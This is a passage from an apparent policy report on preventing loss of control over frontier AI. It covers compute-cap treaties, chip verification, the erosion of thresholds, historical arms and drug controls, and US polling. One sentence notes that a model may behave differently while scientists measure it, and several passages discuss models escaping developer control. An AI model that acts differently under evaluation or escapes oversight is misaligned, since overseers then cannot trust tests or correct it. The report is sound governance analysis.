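| AI Kill Switch Act | Main duty is a working off switch | Homeland Security Secretary, if a system can cause catastrophic harm | Developer must be able to shut the system down |
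| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | Government, by showing a court an imminent risk of mass harm | An order can cover use as well as release |
| Sanders | New federal department polices the industry | Permanent ban on superintelligence | The ban is on the system itself |

### An international cap on training

All of these are national laws, and most of them depend on somebody judging a finished model correctly. Scher and colleagues designed an agreement between states that avoids both problems, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, summarises how a regime based on it would work:

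1. States prohibit any training run above a set amount of computation.
2. They move every large cluster of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
3. Monitoring equipment checks that the chips are not doing prohibited training and that nobody has tampered with them.
4. States track new chips from the factory, so that only monitored data centres receive them.
5. They restrict research that would defeat the cap, such as work on making training more efficient or on spreading it across many small sites.
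6. Each state carries this out at home and lets its rivals check.

Each step covers a gap in the one before. A cap does little if nobody knows where the chips are, and gathering the existing chips does little if new ones go elsewhere. Even tracking every chip would not be enough if a better method let someone train the same model on a few of them.

The regime controls training because running a model is much harder to police. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. People could keep using existing models as long as those were not dangerous, so the world would keep most of AI's current benefits. If someone had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster capable of running it, which Barnett thinks may be too difficult.

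Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for halting the development of superintelligence, so he is not neutral on whether a halt is a good idea. His analysis is still useful to people who disagree with him, because a government that only wanted to slow or steer AI development would need most of the same equipment.

This is the only one of these designs that could be enough even if nobody has solved alignment. It would require a cap set below the danger point, nearly complete knowledge of where the chips are, effective research restrictions, and compliance by every state able to train a frontier model. It would also have to last until somebody learned to build such systems safely. If one of those conditions failed slightly, the regime might still delay the danger, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

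### How rivals could check each other

Verification is easiest at the factory, because so few plants make advanced AI chips. Finding chips that have already been sold is harder. States could use satellite images, analysis of power supplies, and purchase records to look for hidden data centres, and they could require that new chips work only if they report their location. Smuggled chips are a problem because there may be no records to follow.

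Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed security processor that would sit alongside each AI chip and prove certain facts about how its owner has used it, or block prohibited uses. A state would reasonably worry that a rival had built a back door into that processor. One solution is to install two, one designed and made by each bloc, and have the device lock itself if their outputs disagree. Neither bloc then has to trust the other's processor, but the two processors still need an enclosure that neither bloc can open unnoticed.

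Testing would back up the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest pulling one finished device in every thousand at random and examining it thoroughly. If somebody slips *n* compromised devices into production, and examiners always recognise one when they see it, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that sampling catches at least one compromised device is 0.1% if there is only one, 63% if there are 1,000, and almost 100% if there are 10,000, which is at the low end of what frontier training takes. Sampling therefore protects well against a secret training run but hardly at all against theft, because one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model.

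Aarne and Petrie think a basic version of the whole system could be running fairly quickly and could become very reliable with time. Barnett is more cautious about the equipment and wants governments to pay to develop it beyond prototypes, because it would have to withstand attacks by states. If states did not trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips had no power. That check is simple and convincing, but nobody could use the chips while they were off.

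Research is the hardest part to verify. Barnett suggests keeping track of the fairly few people who can advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly. A government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing that they had stopped publishing or moved to a military base. Tracking researchers stops working once AI systems can do the research themselves, because the government would no longer need to recruit people.

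### How a fixed cap wears away

A cap on computation has a limited life because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The formula is

computation needed after *t* years = computation needed today ÷ (yearly factor)ᵗ

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today. If that number falls by a factor of 3 each year, training the model in two years would take 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 10²⁵ operations. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, training would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3,600, or about 3 × 10²². These estimates differ by a factor of 400, so a government that set a cap today would have very little idea how long it would keep such a model from being trained.

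| Yearly factor | Computation needed after two years | Time until a cap of 10²⁵ no longer prevents the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 10²⁵ | About 2 years |
| 60 | About 3 × 10²² | About 7 months |
| 1.5 (if limits on research worked) | About 4 × 10²⁵ | Nearly 6 years |

The last row uses an invented rate, but it shows why the agreement has to restrict research as well as computation. Barnett expects governments to need some restriction of this kind if they want to hold AI back for more than a few months.

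The size of the cluster matters as much as the cap. If an advanced chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and the regime leaves clusters of 16 chips unmonitored, such a cluster would take about 500 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, about 50 years to perform 10²⁵, and less than two months to perform 3 × 10²². At the fast end of the range, somebody with a cluster that small could therefore train the forbidden model within a few years of the cap taking effect. Inspectors would have to start looking for ever smaller clusters long before then.

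These figures assume that efficiency keeps improving at a steady rate, and that improvements found on large clusters also work on tiny ones. Both assumptions may be too pessimistic. Some improvements may need very large experiments, which the cap would prevent.

### How governments could lose the option

Even governments that don't want a halt now might want one later. Barnett lists 15 ways they could lose the ability to impose one, in four groups: they lose track of the hardware, the training cap stops working, someone builds a dangerous model, or the politics becomes too difficult. He also rates how easily each could be reversed.

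He considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse. Two are discoveries about efficiency, which nobody can make researchers forget, and new approaches that need less training or get more out of running a model for longer. The other three are building a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing one that can survive without human help. He considers four reversible, and three of those are political: the influence of AI companies, states refusing inspections, and unwillingness to enforce the rules. Governments can change their minds about those three. It makes sense to worry first about the technical developments, even though the political obstacles are more visible.

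Building a dangerous model would be nearly irreversible, even if the developer never released it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also produces many copies across many chips. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival state. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Every bill that tests a model only after training, including SAFE, has this weakness.

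Nobody knows where the point of no return is, and there may be no sign of it until afterwards. Barnett therefore recommends starting early with steps that impose little burden. Governments could keep track of AI chips, encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips, and limit exports of chip-making equipment. They could also require developers to report capabilities and incidents, possibly with resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. These steps would do little to reduce the risk by themselves, because they don't halt AI development. They would let a later government act quickly, and are useful only if one does.

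### Whether the law can define self-improvement

A rule against automated AI research has to distinguish it from ordinary engineering, and the boundary is unclear. A programmer who accepts a model's suggestion for a faster training script is using AI to improve AI. A legal definition that covered this would outlaw much of modern software work. If the definition covered only a system that designs its successor with no human involvement, a company could comply by adding a token human approval step.

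SAFE leaves the details to CAISI, which could revise them as practices changed. "Meaningful human oversight" still needs a measurable definition. A researcher who approves 500 experiments in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each, which would be hard to call meaningful. A regulator could set a minimum time for review, limit how much computation AI systems may use without a person's approval, or require that people be able to explain each major change. Companies would find ways around any single one of these rules, but tax law has the same problem and still raises a lot of revenue.

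At least one frontier developer seems to think self-improvement is measurable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint the developer published in June 2026, which would make CAISI the government's main institution for measuring recursive self-improvement. Measuring self-improvement is easier than prohibiting it, but a regulator with a year or two of measurements would be much better placed to write the prohibition.

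### Whether monitoring is too intrusive

The burden of these regimes varies greatly. The bills would affect a small number of companies, and resident examiners are routine in banking and nuclear power. The international cap would let foreign inspectors into data centres, including some that hold military secrets. Its research restrictions would also limit what scientists may study and publish, which is a serious drawback in a free society.

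The hardware part need not affect most people. Aarne and Petrie would regulate only the most powerful chips and think that consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. They accept that someone could still obtain small amounts of unmonitored computing power, on the grounds that the largest risks come from the most powerful models. This argument holds in the early years of a regime but weakens as efficiency improves, because inspectors would have to go after smaller and smaller clusters. The regime would therefore intrude least if governments acted early and slowed the research that makes small clusters dangerous.

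The power to switch off other people's chips is dangerous. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc might exploit deliberate flaws in the security processor to restrict its rival's chips in unexpected ways. Having both blocs supply processors protects them from each other, but it protects other countries only as long as the two don't collude. It doesn't protect citizens if their own government uses the system against them.

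### Whether computation is a good proxy for danger

Regulators count the computation used in training because they can do it before a model exists and a developer cannot easily hide a training run that takes tens of thousands of chips. But computation is a poor guide to danger, since a small model refined for hacking may be more dangerous than a large one trained to predict the weather.

The proxy works well enough for deciding which developers to examine. FRONTIER uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for this, and assessors then examine the developer's actual precautions. However, the July version lets the regulator raise the threshold by rule but not lower it. This protects small companies from creeping regulation, but for loss of control the power to lower the threshold matters more, because the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of 3 a year, a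 model as capable as one that just crosses the threshold today could be built in two years with about a ninth of the computation, and the law would not cover it. Letting the regulator move the threshold in either direction, and add individual models based on test results, would avoid this.

The international cap relies much more heavily on the proxy, since it would prohibit training based on computation alone. It would stop some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones. Its defenders can answer that a crude rule that rivals can verify is better than a precise one they can't. This is persuasive if the danger is imminent and catastrophic, but much less so if it is remote, because some of the harmless projects it stopped would be useful medical and scientific ones.

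### Resilience as an alternative

Another objection is that the effort would be better spent on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples include fixing software flaws quickly, keeping hospitals running without their computers, and screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

Resilience has two advantages over any cap on training. It doesn't require anyone else to cooperate, so a hospital with a working backup is better protected against any rogue model, including one trained secretly in a country that never signed an agreement. The backup also helps against ordinary criminals and power cuts, so the money isn't wasted if the forecasts of catastrophe turn out to be wrong.

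Resilience is most useful against a bounded loss of control, from which people can recover if they have prepared. It helps much less against a strict loss of control, which by definition is irreversible, and a system far more capable than the defenders could search for weaknesses they had overlooked. So the disagreement is largely about how capable AI will become and how fast. If human institutions set the pace, defenders will have time to adapt, and strict rules would impose large burdens for a modest gain. If automated research produces a much more capable system within months, most preparations will be half finished when it arrives.

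The effects of the two approaches also multiply. If a law halved the chance that a model escapes control, and better defences stopped half of all escapes from becoming catastrophes, the risk of catastrophe would fall to a quarter of its original level. The developer's blueprint described by the Institute for Security and Technology combines federal evaluation of frontier models with a national resilience strategy for computing, biological threats and cybersecurity. The two approaches compete for legislators' attention, and a government could use a resilience budget as an excuse to avoid confronting powerful companies. But evaluators who learn early what a new model can do are also best able to tell hospitals and power companies what to prepare for.

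## How binding control was won over other dangerous technologies

Governments have brought other dangerous technologies under binding control, although nobody has tried the stricter regimes proposed for AI. Legislators sometimes acted within months of a disaster, while some diplomatic negotiations took decades. Some of the controls worked well, and at least one failed badly. These histories show which political conditions usually preceded binding control, but they can't settle what would work for AI.

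### What the statistics say about treaties

Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health law, and his colleagues reviewed every quantitative study of treaty effects they could find and published the review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2022. In his summary, Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says the ten-year project searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, his co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the team ended up analysing 53 treaties. To compare outcomes as different as trade and child labour, they converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty).

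Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, for example, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

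Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other authority can impose a penalty such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, probably because each side can withdraw what it has given. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade agreements exchange benefits, whereas a country gains nothing comparable when another country treats its own citizens well. With disarmament, one state acting alone can endanger all the others, so every state wants proof that the rest are complying. The same would be true of a treaty against losing control of AI.

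The enforcement result is weaker than it sounds. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental ones and none of the other 28. Outside trade and finance, the finding therefore depends on only two treaties, both environmental, which may have worked better for some other reason. However, the team had announced the comparison beforehand in a published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not find it by trying dozens of others.

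A z-statistic also measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. Suppose one treaty raises trade by 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and another cuts pollution by 20%, with a standard error of 15 points. The first has a z-statistic of 4 and the second only about 1.3, although the second's estimated effect is ten times larger. The review also left out treaties between only two countries, including the arms-control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which are arguably the closest model for a deal between two AI rivals.

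The hardest problem in judging whether treaties work is that countries choose which ones to join. If they join only those they already meant to obey, a treaty looks effective even though it has changed nothing. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this bias exists but argues that a treaty can attract willing countries and still restrain them afterwards. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, suspect that some apparent successes of human rights treaties only reflect long-term trends. Hoffman's team found the largest effects at signing, much smaller ones at ratification and none when a treaty came into force. They think the negotiations themselves change how governments behave, but governments may equally be signing up to what they were about to do anyway.

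The review is a better guide to an international cap on AI training than to a national AI law, because national governments have courts and police and treaty bodies do not. It also gives little reason to expect much from a treaty that relies on disclosure alone. Voluntary international codes may do no better. In *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*, most interviewees in four rich countries said, both eleven months and four years after the code was adopted, that it had led to no significant policy change.

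### Ozone: a modest rule that got stricter

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in fridges, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays by 1978, which was easy because pump sprays did the same job. Limits on other uses stalled until 1985, when scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, six months before scientists firmly attributed the loss to CFCs.

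By then the producers had changed sides. DuPont, the largest, had long argued that the science was too uncertain for new limits, but in September 1986 it backed an international limit. American producers were worried that Congress would otherwise regulate them alone, while a treaty would bind their foreign competitors too. In March 1988, days after the scientists' finding about the cause, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. They brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so stopping was much easier than giving up its main business would have been.

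The Montreal Protocol spurred research on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, which counts against the popular explanation that the treaty succeeded because industry already had them. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) counted the patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes, and compared them with counts for similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The treaty increased patents on the substitutes by about 400% and articles by about 500%, though a second statistical method gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%. Patents also rose gradually from 1989, whereas a sudden burst in 1987 would be expected if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

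In 1987 companies could make the early cuts in CFCs cheaply, by recycling them and using them more efficiently. For refrigeration and air conditioning, they had identified promising substitutes but still had to test them for toxicity and redesign equipment to use them. The Montreal Protocol therefore started with a 50% cut by 1998. The treaty helped prompt research that made further cuts look affordable, and governments then turned the 50% cut into a complete ban in 1990 and 1992.

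This is one of the more encouraging findings for AI regulation because it suggests that a binding rule can prompt some of the safety research it depends on. But chemists had known the candidate molecules on paper for decades, whereas AI researchers have no equivalent list of methods that would probably control a system much more capable than people.

The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members and threatened to ban imports of goods they made with CFCs, so a country could not profit by taking over the business that members gave up. CFC production and use fell by more than 80% within a decade.

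Governments checked compliance through national reports, and scientists could check the reports by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, although reported production was close to zero. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. AI has no equivalent of these air measurements, which anyone can take and which eventually reveal a violation anywhere.

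### Nuclear weapons: a failed plan and a narrower bargain

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 made the danger of nuclear weapons clear, but binding control took another quarter of a century. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was running.

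The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls were agreed, and refused to give up its veto. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The Americans would have had to disarm without inspections, and the Soviets would have had to accept inspections and forgo a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was much less ambitious. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for access to civil nuclear technology. The five countries that already had the bomb promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union had been through the Cuban missile crisis and seen China become the fifth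 nuclear power, and neither wanted a sixth. Many of the countries that renounced the bomb also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, which partly substituted for having their own weapons.

West German and Japanese firms, whose countries had no nuclear weapons, feared that inspectors would learn their commercial secrets while competitors in nuclear-armed countries escaped inspection. To reassure them, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear facilities to inspectors as well.

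Inspectors account for nuclear material by weight, and the IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. This works well at declared sites. But Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded in 1997 with an optional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Detecting a violation is also of limited use if nobody is able or willing to stop it. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium in 1992, but the country still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

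The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Alliances and American pressure explain some of the difference. The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that already had weapons. The world had about 40,000 warheads when governments signed it and about 70,000 by the mid-1980s. This is a serious weakness in the treaty as a model for AI, because the organisations most likely to lose control of a frontier model are the ones already in the lead.

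### Biological weapons: a ban that nobody could check

Governments agreed to ban biological weapons without a recent disaster to prompt them. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme. The weapons were slow and unpredictable, the United States already had a nuclear deterrent, and American officials worried that the weapons were cheap enough for poorer countries to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 with American, British and Soviet support.

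The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto. Soviet leaders greatly expanded their programme soon after signing and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that grew to employ tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. The British and Americans learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, almost twenty years after the violations began.

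Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and drug companies. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, yet in December the United States still tried to end the negotiations for good. The attack did not lead to verification because the most powerful country involved thought verification would not work.

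### Medicines: a disaster and a bill that was already written

After a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, a 1938 American law required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time, the company could start selling the drug.

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought prices were too high. By the summer of 1962, his opponents had badly weakened his bill. Then, on 15 July, *The Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking its distributor for better evidence. In countries that had allowed it, thalidomide had harmed roughly 10,000 babies whose mothers took it while pregnant. Congress unanimously passed a strengthened bill, and President Kennedy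 signed it on 10 October.

The best-known part of the 1962 law required proof that a drug was effective, although thalidomide was an effective sedative and the problem was that it was unsafe. Companies had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, and they could no longer start selling a drug merely because the FDA had missed a deadline. These provisions passed because Kefauver's staff had been working on reform for years. The final law left out the measures against high prices, which the companies had fought hardest.

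The law made a large difference. Experts reviewed about 3,400 drugs that companies had introduced under the old rules and found that almost a third did not work as claimed. But the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had also more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year. Critics replied that the decline had started before the law and had also happened in other countries.

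Congress could reasonably require companies to prove that their drugs worked in 1962 because researchers knew how to test this. A British trial of the antibiotic streptomycin had shown in 1948 how to compare treated and untreated patients fairly. If Congress had made the same demand in 1900, regulators would have had no good way to tell whether a company had met it.

### Which conditions recur

| | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Medicines | Frontier AI |
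|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster or clear measurement | Ozone loss over Antarctica | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None just before the ban | Thalidomide | Break-ins and other mild failures; no agreed measure of risk |
| Affordable alternative | Partly in 1987; much more later | Civil nuclear power and protection by allies | Nuclear deterrence | Drugs that pass the tests | Existing and specialised models, in part |
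| Industry's interest | Largest producer in favour from 1986 | Mixed | Little at stake in 1972; wary of inspections later | Against price measures above all | Some developers want common rules, but frontier models are their main business |
| Powerful states in agreement | Yes | No in 1946; yes in 1968 | Yes | Not needed | No binding agreement |
| Means of checking | Trade data and air samples | Inspections | None | Trials reviewed before sale | Promising for chips; weak for how models behave |
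| Result | Very successful | Slowed the spread, not the arms race | The Soviet Union cheated for almost twenty years | Successful, perhaps at the cost of some new drugs | |

The biological weapons ban differs most clearly from the three controls that worked at least in part because it had no means of checking compliance. North Korea's case suggests that checking is not enough without consequences, which fits Hoffman's finding that oversight alone made no measurable difference. These cases don't prove either point. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and four cases cover at most four of those combinations, so it is impossible to tell from them how much each condition mattered.

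A treaty seems to need agreement among the most powerful states, though the Soviet Union supported the biological weapons ban and still broke it. A national law doesn't need that agreement. American lawmakers could bind any drug company that wanted to sell in the United States, and other countries passed similar laws in the following years. National laws protect people less well against AI, because a drug harms the patients who take it, while a model that escapes control abroad could cause damage anywhere.

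Disasters helped in three of the cases, but none was enough by itself. The thalidomide disaster led to a law within months because a bill and an agency already existed. Hiroshima led to neither a quick treaty nor a strict one. This is a good reason to draft AI bills and train evaluators before a disaster, even if the bills have little chance of passing at the time.

Measurements may be able to prompt binding regulation without a disaster, as they largely did for ozone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a suggestion by a researcher named Righetti that evaluators design tests whose results would clearly persuade policymakers to step in. One hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. A persuasive trial of loss of control would be harder to run safely.

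Industry support made the ozone treaty easier to reach, but Congress passed the drug law after years of resistance from drug companies. DuPont's change of position offers only limited encouragement for AI. Some AI developers have asked for rules that also bind their rivals, much as DuPont did, but OpenAI and Anthropic would find it far harder to give up frontier models than DuPont did to give up CFCs, which were a small part of its business.

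AI should be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because its supply chain depends on fewer manufacturers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He proposes that countries should be able to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. This would combine the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of access to technology with the Montreal Protocol's use of trade pressure. The scheme would put little pressure on a country that could make enough advanced chips of its own.

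Inspectors would also need to know what to count. Most treaty proposals count training computation, but the thresholds in those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Nuclear inspectors have an agreed threshold for plutonium, 8 kilograms. In testing models, AI regulators are closer to where drug regulators were in 1900, before controlled trials were established, than in 1962, when US law began requiring such trials as evidence that a drug worked.

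### The cases that people forget

People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked. If a researcher studies only famous successes, any condition they share will look like a cause, even if it was just as common among the failures. Including the Baruch Plan and the biological weapons ban reduces this problem, but all four histories still ended with some kind of binding rule.

Failed attempts at control that left nothing behind are harder to find. In 1899 governments agreed for five years not to drop explosives from balloons. Several major powers refused to renew the ban in 1907, and in the First World War both sides bombed cities from the air. This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI, because governments gave up the restriction just as aeroplanes were making it important.

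A fairer study would list every dangerous technology that governments seriously tried to control, including the failed attempts, and count how often each condition was present. Hoffman's review comes closest because it did not start with successful cases, and its results are much worse than the ozone case. But it covers only treaties that governments concluded and researchers later studied. The five conditions are therefore more useful for identifying what an AI proposal lacks than for predicting whether it will succeed.

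### Whether AI is too different

Some differences between AI and earlier technologies do make control harder. An inspector can check a plutonium stockpile by weighing it, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. An AI model may also behave differently while scientists are measuring it, which was not a problem with CFCs. Belfield accepts that his comparison with nuclear technology holds only while frontier training needs enormous computing power.

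These differences matter most to anyone copying the technical parts of an earlier regulatory regime. The political problems carry over better because they don't depend on whether the product is a chemical or a computer program. A company will resist a rule that binds it but not its competitors, and a government will hesitate to restrain its own industry if it can't see what rival countries are doing.

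AI also differs from these cases in how quickly governments may need to act. It took 13 years to go from Molina and Rowland's paper to the Montreal Protocol, and 25 from Hiroshima to a working non-proliferation treaty. Belfield expects that institutions for AI could also take years or decades to build. If AI systems start to do most AI research, governments may not have that long. The drug law was the fastest of the four cases. Congress passed it for its own market and gave it to an agency that already had reviewers and the legal power to reject drugs.

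## Polls, elections and lawmaking in the United States

In 1962 Congress went from a newspaper report about thalidomide to a signed drug law in 87 days. Whether it can respond similarly to AI matters more than what any other legislature does, because most frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, are American. The European Union can take a model off its own market, but it has little power over what those companies train or test in American data centres.

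A federal bill needs a simple majority in the House of Representatives. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The president then has to sign the bill. If he vetoes it, Congress can override him only with two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but senators can object to provisions that have little to do with taxes or spending. Those provisions would include most safety rules.

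### What Americans say they want

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI under control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 91% of adults said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who said it was very important. That question is easy to agree with because it leaves "guardrails" undefined and includes no drawback. But support was almost as high, at 86%, for making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and only 9% were against.

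The pollsters also offered four options for the pace of development. Of the respondents, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A rule that slows developers down therefore has much more support than a permanent ban like the one Bernie Sanders proposed.

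These figures are weaker evidence of public concern about loss of control than they seem. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A law that dealt only with misuse could satisfy many of these people but do little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

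*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. But nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, so a politician could respond to public worry about AI with a jobs bill.

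Republicans and Democrats mostly agree on regulating AI in general terms. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Divisions appear when people have to choose between things they value. In *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026), Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42% when asked to choose between making sure AI is safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards.

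In other forced-choice polls, voters have favoured regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, and having no regulation always lost. The institute favours regulation and wrote the policy descriptions, which gives it some influence over the answers.

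These polls can't show whether mentioning China greatly reduces Republican support for regulation, because the pollsters asked different people different questions in different months. A survey experiment could test this by asking half the respondents, chosen at random, a question that mentions China and asking the other half the same question without the mention. Any large difference in the answers would then come from the wording.

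### Support without priority

Politicians pay attention to the issues that decide people's votes, which can be very different from the policies people support. In a Fox News poll reported on 28 May 2026, nearly eight in ten registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The next day, another pollster began asking 3,008 registered voters to name their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

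In the same poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought this but didn't rank AI among their top two issues, which leaves about 2% who thought it and did. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, so they were hardly more likely than other voters to call AI a top issue. They may think the danger is distant, and they may also doubt that politicians can do anything about it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has hardly changed since 2023.

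In a congressional district of 300,000 voters who match these polls, about 258,000 would support independent safety standards, but only 18,000 would have AI among their top two issues, and some of those would care mainly about jobs. A representative who ignores AI safety would risk losing some of the 18,000, which matters only in a close race. But a company or donor that would lose billions from a strict rule is certain to notice how the representative votes.

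The June figure predates the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings of September, so AI may rank higher now. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll, published on Election Day, in which 42% of registered voters said that limiting the construction of AI data centres was very important to them or their most important issue. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier 6%, because respondents could call any number of issues very important. People also oppose data centres for reasons unrelated to losing control of a model, such as electricity bills.

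The 2028 presidential election may make AI a more prominent issue. Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, according to a poll by Transformer that Hashim and colleagues summarise for the publication. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of voters consider it essential or important for the candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Because the question combines the two subjects, we can't tell how many voters cared about regulation.

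### A veto, a moratorium and an executive order

Legislators had been trying to pass strict AI rules for two years before the incidents of 2026. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of the state's current law. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size rather than how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

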